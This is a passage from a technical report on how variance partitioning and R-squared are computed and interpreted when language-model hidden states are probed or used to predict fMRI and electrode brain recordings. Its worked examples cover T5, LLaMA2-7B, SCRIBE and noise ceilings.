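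The lexical set also measures word identity imperfectly. Its vectors predicted part of speech with 62.8 percent accuracy, even though most English words have only one part of speech. Some of the syntactic share may therefore be word identity that the vectors missed. A better test would enter position and length as a separate set and add an indicator for each word to the lexical set.

The size of a feature set also affects its measured contribution. When the researchers reduced the lexical vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic set, the lexical contribution fell to about 57 percent of its original value. With 10 numbers, it fell to 29 percent. They therefore trusted comparisons of the same feature across models more than rankings of different features. One such comparison across models showed that both lexical and syntactic features contributed more in BERT than in the speech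 models.

### What the denominator does

With one feature and one direction in the hidden states, it makes no difference which of them is the target. R-squared is the squared correlation either way. Adding a baseline breaks this symmetry. In the earlier worked example, the rating T correlated 0.6 with the positive-word count B and 0.5 with the direction H, and B and H correlated 0.5. The two unique shares are:

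predicting T: unique H = 0.2² / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.053

predicting H: unique T = 0.2² / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.063

The partial R-squared is 0.083 in both cases, because it treats the two variables alike.

The difference becomes much larger when the target is a whole hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has 768 uncorrelated numbers, each with a variance of 1, and one of them is an exact copy of the rating. A decoding probe predicts the rating with an R-squared of 1, but the rating explains only 1/768 of the hidden state's variance, or about 0.0013. So a feature can have a low share in an Encoding Probe even when the hidden state represents it perfectly.

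If the copied number has a variance of 768 and the other 767 numbers still have a variance of 1, the rating explains 768/1,535, or about half, of the total variance, although it still determines only one of the 768 numbers. Averaging the R-squared values of the individual numbers would again give 0.0013. This case is plausible because transformers often have a few dimensions with much larger variance than the rest.

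Papers need to state how they combined R-squared across dimensions. Shen and colleagues divide the residual sum of squares by the total sum of squares. If both sums run over all dimensions, the dimensions that vary most dominate the result. Averaging the R-squared of each dimension counts them all equally, but that doesn't measure importance either, because a later layer can multiply a small signal by a large weight.

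### A partition with a known source of overlap

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) partitioned the variance in word vectors from T5, a pretrained language model that many image generators use to encode prompts. They trained small image generators to draw two objects from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". T5 gives each token a vector of 4,096 numbers that reflects the whole prompt. The target was the vector for the word naming the second object's shape, "circle" in this example.

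| Feature of the prompt | R² alone | Unique R² |
|---|---|---|
| Color and shape of the second object | 0.578 | 0.439 |
| Spatial relation | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Shape of the first object | 0.189 | 0.050 |
| All three | 0.749 | |

(The paper labels the last column "partial R²", but the values are shares of the total variance. For the spatial relation, the partial R-squared in this report's sense is 0.324.)

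The unique shares add up to 0.610, which leaves 0.139 of shared variance. Unlike in most probing studies, we know its source. The two objects always have different shapes, so knowing the first shape rules out one possibility for the second. The relation shares no variance with the other features because the prompts combine every relation equally often with every pair of objects.

These scores come from the same 264 prompts that the regression was fitted on. Since the features need only 14 free weights, adjusted R-squared is 0.734, slightly below the unadjusted 0.749. Another version of the partition enters the second object's color and shape as separate effects and explains 0.732 of the variance. This is 0.017 below the unadjusted score because separate effects can't capture what is specific to combinations of color and shape.

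The image generator passes each T5 vector through a small network before using it. In the network's output, the relation's unique share rose from 0.121 to 0.213, and the total R-squared fell from 0.732 to 0.534. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generator amplifies the relation. But the total variance, which is the share's denominator, changed as well. If the network had left the variance due to the relation unchanged and reduced the total variance by 43 percent, the share would have risen by the same amount. Reporting both variances would distinguish between these explanations.

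A component that explains a modest share of a vector's variance can still have a large effect on the generated image. The researchers subtracted the part of the vector associated with one relation and added three times the part associated with another. The generator then moved the objects to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colors. Adding "the" before the second object's name also shifted the vector along these directions, and in the largest model the share of images with the right relation fell from 81 to 50 percent.

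### Brain recordings as the target

When the target is a brain recording, the hidden states are predictors again. An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small volumes called voxels and takes a reading from each about every two seconds. Researchers align the features of each word with these readings and include delayed copies of the features, because blood flow takes several seconds to respond. They fit a separate regression for each voxel, so every voxel has its own variance partition.

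*Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* calculated the seven parts for three sets of features: single speech sounds, pairs and triples. It then corrected the R-squared values for estimation errors that could lead to "nonsensical results", such as a negative unique share. Suppose the baseline scores 0.030, the hidden states 0.050 and the joint model 0.046. The baseline's unique share is then 0.046 − 0.050 = −0.004. One possible correction makes the smallest changes to the scores that leave no part negative. Here it would change the scores of the hidden states and the joint model to 0.048 each, which raises the baseline's unique share to 0 and that of the hidden states from 0.016 to 0.018.

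This correction is reasonable for a unique share, which can't be negative in the population. Applying it to shared variance would erase real suppression. It also biases averages over thousands of voxels, as setting negative scores to zero does, so the uncorrected averages are worth reporting too.

The speech-sound study used banded ridge regression and fitted all its regressions with the penalties chosen for the joint model. This can distort the partition when two feature sets overlap. In the joint model, one set may get a very large penalty because the other already explains the same variance. With that penalty, the first set scores close to zero even when fitted alone, so the variance the two share is wrongly counted as unique to the second.

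Reporting the square roots of R-squared values also means that the parts no longer add up to the total. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, which partitions brain activity between features of speaking and listening, reports square roots so that readers can compare them with correlations. Suppose two unique shares are 0.04 and 0.01, the shared variance is 0.04 and the total is 0.09. The square roots of the parts are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5, but the square root of the total is 0.3. Taking square roots also makes the smaller unique share look half as large as the other, when it is a quarter as large.

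### Noise ceilings

A person's brain responds somewhat differently each time they hear the same story, and nothing computed from the story can predict these differences. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score possible despite them. If a proportion ρ of a signal's variance would repeat when the person heard the story again, the highest possible R-squared is ρ and the highest possible correlation is √ρ.

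Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, calculate such a ceiling for human ratings. SCRIBE has four language models rate how strongly each of 65 properties, such as color or pleasantness, applies to a word in its context. To check these scores, the researchers asked people to rate the same properties. For words without context, the reliability of a single person's rating was 0.40. The reliability of an average of eight ratings follows from it:

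ρ = (8 × 0.40) / (1 + 7 × 0.40) = 0.84

The ceiling for a correlation is √0.84 = 0.92. SCRIBE's scores correlated at 0.73 with the average ratings, which is 80 percent of the ceiling. Its share of the explainable variance is lower, at 0.73² / 0.84 = 0.63, so more than a third of that variance remains unexplained.

The noise ceiling resembles the ceiling in Garg's normalized score, but it can be higher than any model could reach from the text alone. People listening to a story respond to the speaker's voice as well as the words. If their responses to the voice are the same at every hearing, they raise the noise ceiling, but a language model that receives only the transcript may be unable to predict them.

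Dividing all parts of a voxel's partition by the same noise ceiling preserves their proportions but changes averages over voxels, because it gives more weight to voxels with unreliable signals. Most studies of this kind therefore exclude voxels with low ceilings.

### How far sentence length and position go

The random splits that Feghhi and colleagues criticized only partly explain why GPT-2 XL predicted brain scans well. When they also tested the model with whole passages held out, adding an untrained version with random weights did not improve predictions based on sentence length and position in the passage. This matters because earlier work had taken the surprisingly good scores of untrained networks as a sign that the transformer architecture itself resembles the brain.

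The trained model explained some variance beyond length and position, but static word vectors accounted for most of that gain once the researchers replaced pronouns with the words they refer to. Word senses and sentence structure contributed a small further amount. These results come mainly from one dataset of short written passages, so they don't show how much a language model would add for people listening to long stories.

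*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that the findings, if correct, undermine the claim that current brain scores reveal a shared mechanism. It contrasts language with vision, where neuroscientists know the order of the main processing stages and can check whether a network's layers match them. For language, the stages are much less clear, and there is no agreed standard for a successful match.

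Later work supports this. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) reports that a 2026 study by Hadidi and colleagues found that the scores depend strongly on random splits, how researchers extract the hidden states, and controls for position and word rate (words per unit of time).

### LLaMA2-7B and 65 semantic properties

In October 2026, Kolling and Toneva published a study that partitioned the variance in fMRI recordings between the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B and the 65 SCRIBE properties. The recordings came from seven people listening to autobiographical stories. The researchers fit the regressions on nine stories and tested them on a tenth. The table gives whole-brain averages as squared correlations.

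| Predictors or part | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B alone | 0.039 |
| Semantic properties alone | 0.028 |
| Joint model | 0.039 |
| Unique to LLaMA2-7B | 0.011 |
| Unique to the semantic properties | 0.0007 |
| Shared | 0.028 |

The semantic properties account for 71 percent of the variance that LLaMA2-7B explains, and LLaMA2-7B accounts for 98 percent of the variance that the properties explain. The R-squared values behind these percentages are small. The study kept only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4. Even if this ceiling is a correlation, at least 0.16 (0.4 squared) of each voxel's variance is explainable, so the joint model explains less than a quarter of the explainable variance on average.

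The 65 properties are easy to interpret, but they are not a simple baseline. They come from four language models, of which one has ten times as many parameters as LLaMA2-7B and two belong to the same family. Kolling and Toneva acknowledge that this might contribute to the overlap. They also point out that LLaMA2-7B's unique share of 0.011 may partly reflect its longer context, since it received at least 256 preceding words while SCRIBE used only ten tokens.

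Word rate may also contribute to the shared variance. SCRIBE scores only content words, and the study sums the scores of all words within each scan, so most of the properties rise together when the speaker talks faster. The researchers found that word rate raises the correlations between properties, though most of the pattern remained after they removed it. The partition has only two sets, so if the hidden states also reflect word rate, any brain response to it counts as shared. A third set containing word rate would separate it from meaning.

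Shimizu and colleagues, for example, repeated part of their analysis with six more predictors, including word frequency and GPT-2's surprisal.

Kolling and Toneva also compared the ten most concrete properties, such as "face" and "music", with the ten most abstract, such as "cognition" and "benefit". The concrete properties shared more variance with LLaMA2-7B across the whole brain and in three of four language regions. This result may concern only the brain data, not the language model. Shared variance equals the R-squared of a set of properties minus that set's unique share. If the unique shares are as close to zero here as for the full set, the comparison mostly shows that concrete properties predict the scans better.

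In the SCRIBE study, SCRIBE shared less variance with syntactic features than LLaMA2-7B did in a frontal region associated with syntax. Kolling and colleagues interpret small overlaps of this kind as a sign that SCRIBE's predictions are more specific to meaning. But LLaMA2-7B predicts the scans better overall, so it has more explained variance to share. Dividing each model's overlap by its own R-squared would make the comparison fairer.

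Removing single properties from the partition had little effect. Removing the most important one, "number", lowered the shared variance by about 3 percent. Removing the top 20 together lowered it by 27 percent, although their separate reductions add up to only 17 percent. Correlated properties can replace one another as long as some of them remain, so their small unique shares understate what they contribute as a group.

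### Comparing a model with its strongest control

Jia used a stricter comparison in June 2026, testing eight small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on three sets of brain recordings. Two came from electrodes in the brain and one from MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. The controls included simple features of the speech, random numbers with the same dimensions as the hidden states, random numbers that change as slowly over time as the hidden states do, and hidden states shifted in time or computed from shuffled words. For each combination of model, layer and recording, Jia subtracted the strongest available control's score from the language model's score.

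| Recordings | Average correlation of the model's predictions | Difference from the strongest control |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, movies | 0.006 | −0.067 |
| MEG, stories | −0.0001 | −0.063 |
| Electrodes, podcast | 0.003 | −0.044 |

The negative differences are weaker evidence against the language models than they seem, because picking the best control favors the controls, just as picking the best layer favors the hidden states. If the model and nine controls had the same true score and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best control would beat the model by 0.074 on average. Comparisons with one kind of control at a time avoid this bias. None of the five that Jia presents shows a clear advantage for the language models. The only positive difference, against hidden states shifted in time, was 0.002.

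The models predicted almost nothing, which is a more basic problem. The 95 percent intervals for all three average correlations include zero. Jia describes positive predictions as widespread, but only 5,541 of 11,232 scores (49 percent) were positive, about what useless predictors would produce. Partitioning requires some explained variance to divide, so researchers should first check that the joint model's score is clearly above zero.

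Of 432 combinations, 67 met Jia's criterion for a real advantage over the controls. Eighteen of these used the embedding layer, which has not yet combined a word with its context, so they aren't evidence that the model's processing of context helps. The analysis recovered a strong artificial signal that Jia added as a test. Real signals are likely to be much weaker, and the study doesn't rule out that other models or a different analysis would predict the same recordings.

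Jia's results also show how correcting for noise ceilings can distort a comparison. One test compared patterns of scores across recording sites instead of the scores themselves. The language models trailed the strongest control by 0.279 for the movies, 0.290 for the stories and 0.185 for the podcast. Dividing by the ceilings changed these deficits to 0.283, 0.309 and 0.882. The podcast's deficit went from the smallest to by far the largest, probably because its recordings were the least reliable. Jia accepted reliabilities as low as 0.10, and dividing by 0.10 makes any difference ten times larger.

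### The language model or the brain data?

If the unique share of LLaMA2-7B in the October partition isn't an artifact, the model's hidden states contain information about the story that the 65 properties lack, in a form that a linear regression can use. The size of the share depends just as much on the recordings as on the model. Suppose the hidden states add 5 percent of the repeatable signal to what the baseline explains. Their unique share is then 0.02 in a voxel with a reliability of 0.4 and 0.01 in a voxel with a reliability of 0.2, although the language model is the same.

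A unique share of zero is even weaker evidence about the model. For example, LLaMA2-7B might represent how a word is spelled, but if spelling has no measurable effect on the brain activity of people who only hear the word, it can't improve the prediction of that activity. A probe that predicts spelling from the hidden states would be the right test of whether the model represents it.

The 71 percent refers only to the small part of LLaMA2-7B's hidden states that helps to predict the brain scans, so it does not mean that semantic properties make up 71 percent of the hidden states. To find out how much of the hidden states' own variance the 65 properties explain, a researcher would have to make the hidden states the target, as in the Encoding Probe.
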